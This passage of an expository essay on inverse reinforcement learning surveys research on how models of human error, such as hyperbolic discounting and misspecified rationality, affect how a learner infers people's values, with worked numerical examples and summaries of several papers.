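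The test distinguishes two kinds of user who both want successes. It would misclassify a third kind, who keeps choosing the option because they like it for its own sake, as a loyal supporter keeps going to watch a losing team. An experiment can therefore separate a bias from accurate learning once we assume what the person wants, but that assumption has to come from outside the experiment.

### What evidence on human error can contribute

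Measurements of bias have the same limitation. We cannot tell from the laboratory figure of 0.75 for present bias whether the patient choice or the impatient one is the mistake.

A learner that has settled this question can use the laboratory figure of 0.75. Suppose the person takes the cake at lunch but chooses fruit when ordering a week ahead. Let the cake be worth 1 and the fruit *F*, and assume that the present bias is a mistake. In the order placed a week ahead, the bias reduces both values equally, so *F* must be above 1. At lunch it reduces only the later benefit of the fruit, so 0.75*F* must be below 1, which puts *F* between 1 and 1.33. Without the laboratory figure, the learner would know only that *F* is above 1.

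If the learner instead assumes that people know best what they want when the food is in front of them, it infers from the same two choices that *F* is below 1 and that the advance order was the error, so it serves cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of normative assumptions would allow a learner to infer the rest from data. Shah and colleagues, for instance, assume either that people are close to optimal or that the learner knows their goals in some tasks. Evidence on error makes such assumptions more useful. If the assumption is that people discount later rewards too much, experiments can measure how much they discount, but the designers or the person whose behaviour is being studied must still decide how much is too much.

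## What a wrong model of human error costs

Even if designers decide that people discount the future too much, they still have to put a formula and a number into the learner's model of the person, and both will be somewhat wrong for any individual. If a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values, better psychology will steadily produce better learners. But if a small error can reverse the inferred values, value learning has a serious problem, because nobody will ever have an exact model of human choice.

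### Alice and the paper

Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which has a tedium penalty of 1, or wait, which has no immediate penalty. If she works, she later receives a reward *R*, minus a tiny delay penalty that grows each day she waits. A learner is given both penalties and tries to infer *R* from her choices. Alice waits for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

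A fully rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all. Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on Alice's case. The first assumed that she chose optimally apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the work of writing it. The second learner also allowed that she might be a hyperbolic discounter, and it never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

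An invented example shows how someone can keep putting off a paper they care about. Suppose *R* is 5 and arrives ten days after Alice does the work, and her impatience, *k*, is 0.2 per day. Working today is worth 5/3 − 1 = 0.67 to her. Working tomorrow is worth 5/3.2 − 1/1.2 = 0.73, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every morning until the last day, when she works because the only alternative is to get nothing. An exponential discounter would not keep waiting, because they would find any paper worth writing tomorrow worth writing today as well.

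The ninth day does little to correct the first learner. Its average estimate of *R* returns to roughly where it was before any data, because the learner can fit eight days of waiting and one of work only if Alice's choices are very erratic. It therefore treats her decision to work as noise, although that decision shows she would rather write the paper than miss the deadline. A learner that acted on its day-six estimate might have done worse and filled her remaining days with leisure.

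The second learner's task was easy in one respect, because its list of possible biases included the one that explains Alice's delay. The model would need a different addition to explain why someone waited because they thought the paper would take an hour.

### Good predictions, wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans show that keeping whichever model best predicts a person's actions, a safeguard Alice's case might suggest, can fail. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99%. The share of actions that distinguishes the right values from the wrong ones shrinks as plans take longer to pay off.

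Scoring the models by the probabilities they assign, instead of by correct guesses, helps a little. If the first model gives boring work a 99% chance every day, it gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.4%. The second model scores higher if it gives each day's actual action a probability above about 94.6%. That threshold is lower than 99%, but still demanding for a model of somebody's life plans.

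Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that real behaviour has more detail. The way a person studies, for instance, would show that the reading is for an exam and not for fun. But Steinhardt and Evans also point to a precedent from language modelling. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that ignored it and predicted each word from the words before it scored better. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100. A learner would need some idea of the person's goals to know which predictions those are.

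The data may also stop before day 100. Internet services hold many short records of different people but few that follow one person for years. Even a long record can have systematic gaps. A website may log a student reading course notes every day but not the exam or the job that followed. If the record covers only the boring days, the two models predict it equally well.

### Wrong about the options or the record

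A learner can also misjudge what the person was able to do. If it thinks someone could have taken an action that was impossible for them, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied learners that were wrong about which options were available, and found that the consequences could be catastrophic.

Even deciding what counts as an action requires assumptions about the human mind. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, somebody attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. A program that labels the blow as a chosen action treats it as evidence of what the pilot values. The program cannot tell from the video whether this label is right, because the video does not show the mental process behind the blow.

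Gaps in the record can make a good decision look like a mistake. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider experts such as doctors, who may have seen something that nobody wrote down. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough, a missing observation is a plausible explanation, but a doctor who misread the chart could leave the same record.

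### A counterexample and a guarantee

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan looked for a general relationship between errors in the human model and errors in the inferred reward. Their learner assumes that people follow a policy π̃ and picks the reward parameters θ̃ that make the observed actions most probable. The person actually follows π\* and has reward parameters θ\*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two policies are. It averages, over the person's actions, the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its predicted probability, and it is zero when the policies match.

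Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations. It shows that a person can be as close to the assumed model as one likes in every state, and the squared error in the inferred reward can still exceed half the largest possible value.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 value low numbers, and people with θ near 1 value high ones. This person has θ near 0 and chooses almost exactly as the Boltzmann-rational model predicts, except that they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. If the learner sees them pick 1, it infers that θ is near 1. But the interval has to be extremely narrow to keep the person's policy close to the model's. If it is a trillionth wide and the person overweights it by a factor of a billion, they will choose from it only about three times in 10,000. An observer would therefore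 hardly ever see the choice of 1, which is "likely" in the theorem's sense only because no other single number has a higher probability density.

Hong and colleagues then prove a guarantee for less contrived people:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

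The left side is the expected squared error in the reward parameters. The right side averages the divergence over the states the person actually visits. The guarantee has two conditions:

1. Exactly one value of θ best explains the demonstrations under the person's true policy.
2. Both policies are strongly log-concave in θ. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least the amount *c*. A large *c* means that behaviour responds sharply to the reward, so the data pin θ down and a flaw in the model cannot move the estimate far.

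The second condition roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises cannot become attractive again at higher values. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which even a nearly optimal person violates this condition. Going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, and is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

The repeated choice between A and B, where A is worth 1 more, shows how much the guarantee is worth. Assume that the learner uses β = 1 and knows that the gap lies between −2 and 2. Both biases in the table satisfy the conditions when the learner has plenty of data:

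| Bias against A | KL divergence | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.273 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

For the smaller bias, the bound guarantees an inferred gap of at least 0.11, so the learner will rank A above B. For the larger bias, the bound allows an error greater than the whole range of possible gaps, and the learner does rank B first. Small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values, but the theorem doesn't rule out large ones when the learner ignores a large bias.

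The divergence in the bound compares the model with the person at the person's *true* reward parameters, so it also differs from prediction error. In the second row, the learner ends up predicting the person's choices perfectly, at 38% for A, because it has adjusted the reward to fit, but its model of the person is no better than before. A designer therefore cannot calculate the bound from behaviour alone and has to estimate the divergence from people whose goals are known.

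Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two biases. If the person has false beliefs about what their actions do, the divergence is at most a constant times the error in those beliefs. If the person is short-sighted, it is at most a constant times the error in the discount factor. The constants can be huge. For false beliefs, the constant is 2|*A*|*R*_max/(1 − γ)², where |*A*| is the number of actions and *R*_max the largest reward. With the five actions, reward of 3 and discount factor of 0.98 in their gridworld, this constant is 75,000. The formulas show that the divergence shrinks to zero as the bias does, but they are no use for predicting how large the divergence will be.

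### The tests on simulated and real players

The experimental results were more encouraging than the constants. In three small gridworlds, simulated people could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. They had to avoid lava, and each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some underestimated this chance and headed for the goal too confidently. Others were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint. The learner treated all of them as noisily optimal and tried to infer the goal's value. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the policy divergence.

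Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of Lunar Lander in which the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly.

For the last test, ten people played a simplified version of the game, and the researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model of the player started as a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in more of the program that imitated people. The error in the inferred position fell as the model became more human, and there was no sign that a slightly wrong model led to a large error.

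This supports the idea that catastrophic errors are rare when tasks are simple. In each task the learner had one number to infer, so it had few ways to be wrong. The researchers also improved the model by blending in the right answer, which removes every flaw at the same rate. Research on human error usually corrects one bias at a time, and a model that includes more psychology is not always more accurate. If one bias takes 0.5 off A and another adds 0.5, a learner that ignores both will get the gap right, and a learner that corrects only the first will overestimate it by 0.5. The theorem still holds in this case because the policy divergence rises too.

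### Which errors leave the values intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes about the person do no damage at all. They call the planner that the learner assumes *f* and the person's real planner *g*. After unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function *R_h* that satisfies

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*),$$

where *R\** is the true one. In the strictest version of their test, the learner succeeds if *R_h* ranks all policies in the same order as *R\**. They prove that two reward functions do this exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of three changes:

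- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average;
- *potential shaping*, which pays the person for entering a state and takes back an equivalent amount when they leave.

Suppose a learner that assumes *f* gets the right ranking when *f* is correct. If the person actually follows *g*, the learner is sure to get the right ranking only if the person behaves exactly as *f* would predict for an equivalent reward function. This must hold for every reward function the person might have. A wrong rationality parameter meets the condition because it only rescales the reward. A fixed bias of 0.5 against A does not, because it leaves the order intact when A is worth 1 more than B but reverses it when A is worth only 0.3 more. Skalse and Abate also show that a learner that goes wrong using the full choice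 frequencies can still go wrong if it uses only each person's most frequent choice.

Their definition excludes people whose behaviour the learner's model cannot reproduce with any reward function. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* describes such a case, a simulated driver who pays different amounts of attention to ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The researchers generated 100 drives and fitted rewards, noise and a discount rate to them, but no combination captured the driver's behaviour. This kind of error is less dangerous than most because a poor fit is a sign that something is wrong with the model.

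A pass-or-fail test cannot distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, they remove whatever potential shaping and redistribution can change, scale both functions to the same length, and take half the distance between the results. Functions that rank all policies identically are at distance 0, and a function and its negative are at distance 1. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

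### Why both results can be true

Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function explains the behaviour best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and require every reward function that fits the behaviour to be close to the true one.

Potential shaping shows how much a small error in the discount factor can matter. Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the person's is 0.99. Suppose also that its inferred reward function includes an extra reward of 980 for entering a particular car park, a penalty of 20 for each further step spent there and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving. At 0.98, these terms cancel out however long the visit lasts. They don't change the predicted behaviour, so the learner can't rule them out from the data. Now suppose a machine uses this reward function with the correct factor of 0.99. If it enters and leaves one step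 later, the penalty for leaving is discounted to 990, and the visit has a net value of −10. The machine will therefore avoid a place the person is indifferent to. If the extra rewards and penalties were a hundred times larger, the net value would be −1,000, although the error in the discount factor would still be only 0.01.

A learner that prefers small or simple reward functions would not invent these payments, and a learner with only one number to infer could not represent them. Designers can therefore get closer to Hong's favourable conditions by restricting the reward functions the learner considers. This restriction assumes something about what people can value, and causes its own harm if it leaves out something they do value.

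The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. By that measure, a gap of +0.1 in value between A and B is very close to a gap of −0.1, even though the better choice is different. Gaps of 1 and 10 are far apart, yet they lead to the same choice. A guarantee of a small squared distance is therefore reassuring only when the true differences in value are large by comparison. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist, and warn that relying on their bound where its conditions fail could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

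### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Human error hinders learning in all these results. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that it can also provide information, if the learner knows what kind of error the person makes.

Their main example is a simulated driver who wants to merge into the right-hand lane between two slower cars. The driver may care a little or a lot about speed, and the learner starts with four equally likely possibilities. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the cars in all four cases, so watching the merge reveals almost nothing. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if they care little about speed, but if they care a lot they leave the road to overtake the car in front. The learner knew how far ahead each driver planned:

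| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true preference (25% at the start) | Similarity of inferred and true reward (maximum 1) | Result of acting on the inferred reward (best possible is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The percentages are geometric averages, converted from the paper's logarithmic scores. The other two columns come from a second method, which estimates a single best reward function. The shortest planning horizon gave the most accurate reward but not the best driving, so a closer estimate of a person's values does not always lead to a better result.

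A simpler example shows how mistakes can reveal what a person values. One action is worth θ, which may be 1, 2, 3 or more, and the other is worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so their choices don't reveal which of these values θ has. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time when θ is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Given enough choices, an observer can infer θ from how often the person takes the worthless action. Giles and Chan's beginners similarly revealed their taste in fruit because their mistakes depended on what they liked.

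Chan and colleagues also simulated eight types of irrationality in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. Every type except a version of loss aversion had at least one setting that was more informative than perfect rationality. Optimism worked best, followed by a bias they call the illusion of control, though at a setting that makes people underestimate their control. These comparisons use the most informative strength of each bias. Many other strengths, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse.

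The benefit disappears if the learner models the wrong kind of error. When the simulated people were systematically irrational and the learner assumed Boltzmann noise, it often gave the true reward function a lower probability than it had before seeing any behaviour, so it would have done better to ignore the demonstrations. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a distant one lies beyond their planning horizon. The learner assumes that they considered both and infers that they value the nearby reward almost as much as the distant one.

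Approximate knowledge of a bias recovered much of the loss. In many cases, a learner given the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, was much less harmful than ignoring short-sightedness. This is encouraging for the use of laboratory evidence, which often establishes the form of a bias more firmly than its size for a particular person.

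All the people in this study were simulated, and each had one bias that applied everywhere. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their choices reveal more. This would suit a driving simulator better than a real road, and would work only if people could follow the instructions as consistently as a program does.

### An error that more demonstrations do not remove

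*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, such as different road conditions in a driving simulator. If the learner's model of the expert is right, the loss from acting on the inferred reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

An appendix works out what happens when the model is slightly wrong. It supposes that the expert behaves in every environment as if they had a reward function close to the true one but not identical to it. Up to constant factors, the result is

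$$\text{loss} \;\lesssim\; \text{a term that shrinks with more data} \;+\; \varepsilon_{\text{mis}},$$

where ε_mis is the most that the expert's own behaviour loses in any of the environments, judged by the true reward function. More demonstrations reduce only the first term. The learner gets better and better at reproducing the expert's slightly mistaken goal, and choosing the environments cleverly just gets it there sooner.

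If the only error is in how random the expert is assumed to be, the bound on ε_mis grows with the square of that error, so a 20% error can cause four times as much loss as a 10% error. The rewards keep their order, and the loss arises only because the method counts the right amount of randomness as part of good performance.

The result applies to a narrow class of errors. The proof requires the expert's apparent and true reward parameters to be within 1/*R* of each other, where *R* grows with the length of the task. In the paper's experiments, with tasks of 100 steps, *R* is 202,000, while the parameters have a length of at most 1. The main experiments gave the learner a correct model of the expert, so they did not test the result.

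The analysis doesn't cover a person with a bias like Alice's, because no single reward function explains her behaviour in every environment. She waits when she has nine days left and writes the paper when she has one. To a learner that assumes she chooses rationally, her waiting suggests that the paper is worth less to her than the work, and her writing it suggests that it is worth more. A learner that could set Alice's deadlines would soon find this conflict and could conclude that its model of her was wrong. A learner that only watched her wait with plenty of time left would grow more certain with each observation that she did not care about the paper.

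## How evidence on error can be built into a learning system

A learner can make sense of Alice's delay if its designers have built hyperbolic discounting into its model of her. This design relies most on research on human error because it needs a formula for every bias it corrects. Other designs model only the limits of human attention, learn people's errors from their demonstrations, or ask the person. Designs that rely less on psychology must get the missing information elsewhere, often from tasks in which the designers already know what the person wants.

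### Known biases written into the planner

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers what people want together with what they believe and how they discount the future. Its simulated people walk through a few streets to find somewhere to eat. Because they discount hyperbolically, they may abandon a plan on the way. Economists call people with this bias naive if they expect to keep ranking the options as they do now, and sophisticated if they foresee that their ranking will change and plan around it.

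Both kinds value an action *a* in state *s*, taken *d* steps from now, as

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\right]$$

where *U* is the reward for the action, *k* measures impatience, *s′* is the next state and *a′* is the action the person expects to take there. A naive person predicts *a′* using the delay *d* + 1. A sophisticated person resets the delay to zero, because that is how the choice will look when they get there.

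Suppose *k* is 1 per step. A doughnut shop gives the person 8 on arrival and −4 one step later, and a vegetarian café gives 4 on arrival and another 4 one step later. The short route to the café passes the doughnut shop after six steps and reaches the café after eight. A detour that avoids the shop takes ten.

| Option | Value at the start | Value one step from the doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnuts | 0.64 | 2.67 |
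| Café by the short route | 0.84 | 1.80 |
| Café by the detour | 0.70 | – |

The naive person sets off for the café by the short route but ends up eating doughnuts. The sophisticated person foresees this and takes the detour, because the doughnuts are worth only 0.64 when valued from the start.

In Evans and colleagues' version, another branch of the doughnut shop stood nearer the starting point, so the naive walk was inefficient whichever food the person preferred. Their learner inferred that the person was either naive or choosing very erratically. If the person was naive, they must have preferred the café to doughnuts, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts.

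The learner assigns a probability to every combination of reward function, beliefs, type of discounting, impatience and noise, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem. It starts with all values within fixed limits equally likely. Laboratory evidence could improve on this, for example by supplying the distribution of *k* across people. That would help most when the learner has seen only a few choices, because a few choices often fit several explanations. For instance, a person who took the detour when a nearby noodle shop was closed might have been avoiding temptation, or might have been heading for the shop without knowing it was closed.

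Evans and colleagues compared the learner with human judges. Fifty people saw three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The learner put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of the judges agreed. A learner that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Another test gave clearer results. Its 120 participants had already seen two walks suggesting that the walker liked the café, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of both the failed trip and the detour. People without this background more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the learner also favoured those explanations.

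Agreement with human judges shows that the learner makes assumptions similar to theirs, but the judges could be wrong too. Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard a priority for later work.

Building the wrong bias into a learning system can also do harm. Shah and colleagues return to the graduate student who underestimates how long a paper will take. A system that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again. Designers therefore need evidence about which bias is at work in which situation, as well as a formula for each bias.

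Other researchers have added attitudes to risk. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar and colleagues (2017) describe a cautious person as someone who considers a range of possible probabilities and plans for the worst of them. A wider range means more caution. In a driving game with ten participants, this model fitted people's driving better than one that assumed indifference to risk. The model can measure how cautious a driver is, but it can't show whether that caution is a mistake.

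### Limits on thinking and attention

Designers can model the limits that produce biases instead of listing the biases themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that people plan only part of the way to a goal, carry out that part and then plan again. A learner built this way can infer goals even from plans that fail, because someone who walks into a dead end may still have wanted what lay beyond it.

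*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* applies this approach to attention. Its simulated driver picks a set *C* of objects to attend to, then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of picking a particular set is

$$P(C \mid s) \propto e^{V(s,\pi_C)\, -\, |C|\, +\, H_\lambda(s,C)}$$

where *V(s, π_C)* is how well the resulting plan works on the real road and |*C*| is the number of objects attended to. These two terms describe a sensible use of limited attention. The last term adds habits, whose strengths are the numbers λ. Somebody who learned to drive in southern California, for example, may be in the habit of ignoring ice.

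Suppose a plan that takes an ice patch into account is worth 90 and one that ignores it is worth 80. Attending to the ice subtracts 1 from the first plan, leaving 89 against 80, so the driver almost always attends to it. If a habit of not noticing ice subtracts another 10, the first plan falls to 79 and the driver attends to the ice only 27% of the time.

The learner looks for the habits that make the recorded drives most probable. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers and 125 drives each, it recovered habits concerning ice and traffic cones well, but habits concerning parked cars much less accurately. Hitting a parked car lowers the value of a drive so much that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their habits. If ignoring a parked car reduced the value of a drive from 90 to −20, even a habit of −50 would leave attending to the car at 39 and ignoring it at −20, so the driver would hardly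 ever ignore it. The habit therefore has almost no effect on the recorded drives. The inaccurate estimate does little harm while crashes remain equally bad, but a learner could not use it to predict what the driver would do if crashes became less serious.

A further test used ten scenes from real roads, in which the other vehicles followed the paths their human drivers had taken. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three habits for each of 215 simulated drivers. The habits concerned how other vehicles moved, such as whether they were heading in a different direction from the driver.

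The learner estimated the habits only of simulated drivers, whose focus of attention was set at the start of each drive and never changed. Real drivers shift their attention during a drive, for example when a child runs into the road. The method also requires the driver's reward function as an input, so by itself it measures errors and does not infer values. Designers could combine it with IRL by following Reddy and colleagues' approach and first measuring a person's habits on trips with an obvious goal.

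### A planner learned from demonstrations

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that nobody would have to specify people's biases in advance. The network receives a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Its structure imitates value iteration, which repeatedly calculates each square's value from those of the squares around it. Once the network has learned how a person plans, the learner can infer the person's reward function by adjusting a guess until the network's policy matches the person's.

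Because an unrestricted planner can fit any reward function, they tried two extra assumptions. One is that the learner knows the person's reward function in some tasks:

1. Train the network on 7,000 maps with known reward functions, so that it learns to choose as the person does.
2. Hold the network fixed and infer the reward functions for another 1,000 maps.

The other assumption is that the person plans nearly perfectly:

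1. Simulate a perfect planner on 7,000 maps and train the network to imitate it.
2. Use this network to make a first guess at the person's reward functions from 8,000 demonstrations.
3. Adjust the network and the reward functions together until they fit the person better.

Without the first two steps, nothing keeps the network close to sensible planning, and the inferred reward functions are as useless as the ones Shah described to Filan.

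They tested both algorithms on twelve simulated demonstrators. One planned perfectly, and five were biased: a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that was too confident that its moves would succeed, and one that was too cautious. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the reward a machine earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages for each group of six come from the paper's individual results.

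| Model of the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner trained to plan perfectly | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural planner trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural planner learned by assuming near-perfect planning | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

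Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy far outweighed this benefit. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, the exact planner earned 98% of the maximum and the learned planners about 87%. For demonstrators without noise, learning the biases did no better than training the network to plan perfectly.

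The table also limits that conclusion, because the exact planner did badly with noisy demonstrators and the learned planners did far better. An exact planner that assumed the right amount of noise might have beaten them, but the paper reports no such test. The results therefore favour exact calculation if designers know roughly how people choose, and learning otherwise.

The scoring also hides some mistakes. A machine could do well in these gridworlds by finding the most valuable square and staying there, even if it had misjudged all the others. This probably explains why assuming perfect planning worked so well for biased demonstrators, but a person's values would rarely reduce to a single best option.

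Collecting the data would be harder outside a simulation. Nobody has 7,000 records of one person pursuing known goals. Designers could pool the records of many people, but the network would then learn a single planner for all of them, and the laboratory evidence shows that people differ. Shah and colleagues suggest learning a prior over planners from many tasks, which might reduce the data the learner needs from each person.

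### Comparing demonstrators with one another

If several people demonstrate the same task, a learner can look for errors by comparing them. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with an algorithm they call IRLEED. It assumes that everyone is trying to maximise the same reward function *r*, but that demonstrator *i* misjudges it by ε_i and chooses with precision β_i:

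$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta_i Q_{r+\varepsilon_i}(s,a)}$$

The algorithm adjusts the reward *r*, along with each demonstrator's error in judging it (ε) and precision (β), to make all the demonstrations as probable as possible. More precise demonstrators have more influence on *r*. A penalty on large values of ε prevents the algorithm from setting *r* to zero and attributing all behaviour to individual errors. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which nobody misjudges the reward and everyone has a precision of 1. The policy it learns can do only as well as the average demonstrator.

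In gridworlds with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED earned 30.3% more than ordinary IRL on average. In Lunar Lander, with three demonstrators who were both imprecise and inaccurate, it scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while the same underlying method without IRLEED's corrections scored 0.68 times as much.

One test included human data. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined a program's play at two Atari games with recordings of skilled human players. Adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score at Space Invaders from 768 to 910, while the uncorrected method stayed at about 755. However, the recordings came from screenshots of web browsers and differed from the program's data in colour and timing, so the improvement may come from handling mismatched data rather than from correcting human errors.

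An algorithm that makes the smallest corrections needed for people's values to agree cannot correct an error that everyone shares. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B to three people, whose errors in judging the difference are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. They choose as if the difference were 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the smallest corrections give a shared difference of 1, which is the true value. If their errors are instead −1, −1.5 and −2, they choose as if the difference were 0, −0.5 and −1. The smallest corrections then give a shared difference of −0.5, so the algorithm wrongly concludes that B is better.

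In the gridworld tests, the errors were centred on zero, but present bias and the overweighting of small probabilities push most people in the same direction. IRLEED would therefore wrongly attribute much of their effect to shared values. If laboratory experiments show that people in a given task undervalue A by 1.5 on average, designers could centre the errors on −1.5 and let the algorithm estimate how each person differs from that. Even then, Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that the algorithm will find the true reward function, because other reward functions can fit the demonstrations equally well.

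### A general predictor of human choice

Models trained on large amounts of human data may already contain many biases that nobody has written down as formulas. To use one as a planner, the learner must be able to vary the person's goal. It could describe a possible goal in words and prompt a language model for the probability that someone with that goal would make the observed choice. It could then use that probability as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem and repeat the process for other goals.

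The inferred values would then depend on how the language model expects people to choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared several models' predictions with a large dataset of choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to expected value, the average payout, than people's choices were. A learner with this fault would mistake ordinary errors for unusual tastes. In the 1992 experiments, for example, the typical student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14. If the model expects people to value it at $5, the learner might conclude that the student enjoys gambling.

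They also found that people and language models draw highly correlated inferences from somebody else's choices, apparently because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. This is a problem for the test that Evans and colleagues used, since a learner could agree closely with human judges because it makes the same mistake.

The models in the study included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since replaced, so designers would have to repeat the comparison with the model they meant to use. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on people's actual choices, should have less of this fault in tasks like its training experiments. But participants in such experiments mostly pursue a goal set by the experimenter, such as earning money or points, so accurate predictions there do not show that Centaur could predict how people would pursue their own goals.

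### Questions for the person

A learner can also ask the person questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy with the cup to show it.

Their model gives the person a separate rationality parameter for each feature of the task:

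$$P(\text{path}) \propto e^{\sum_j \beta_j \theta_j \phi_j}$$

Here φ_j measures feature j of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θ_j is how much the person cares about that feature, and β_j is how consistently they attended to it. As with a single β, only the product of β_j and θ_j affects behaviour, so someone who doesn't care (θ_j = 0) moves exactly like someone who cares but paid no attention (β_j = 0).

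The robot tries to tell them apart in five steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A feature that the person controlled carefully should vary little.
2. Compare the variation with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or did not matter.
3. Use a language model to exclude features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.
4. Name the neglected feature, explain that the robot is uncertain about it, and ask for new demonstrations.
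5. Rely on the new demonstrations for the named feature and on the old ones for everything else.

Twelve people tested the request by guiding a real robot arm. The score measured how well the robot's choices served the goals participants had been asked to teach, from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. It rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot demonstrated its current behaviour and left the person to spot the problem.

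Most of the improvement came from the last step. When Merker and colleagues treated the old and new demonstrations alike, naming the feature led to a fall of 0.017. When they used the special weighting for all three kinds of request, the three no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature gives the robot a reason to believe the person was attending to it. Participants' reports support this, because they overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

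*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that shows a person two paths and asks which is better, instead of requiring extra demonstrations. Before the first question, the robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then chooses the pairs of paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most. In simulations, the method scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten.

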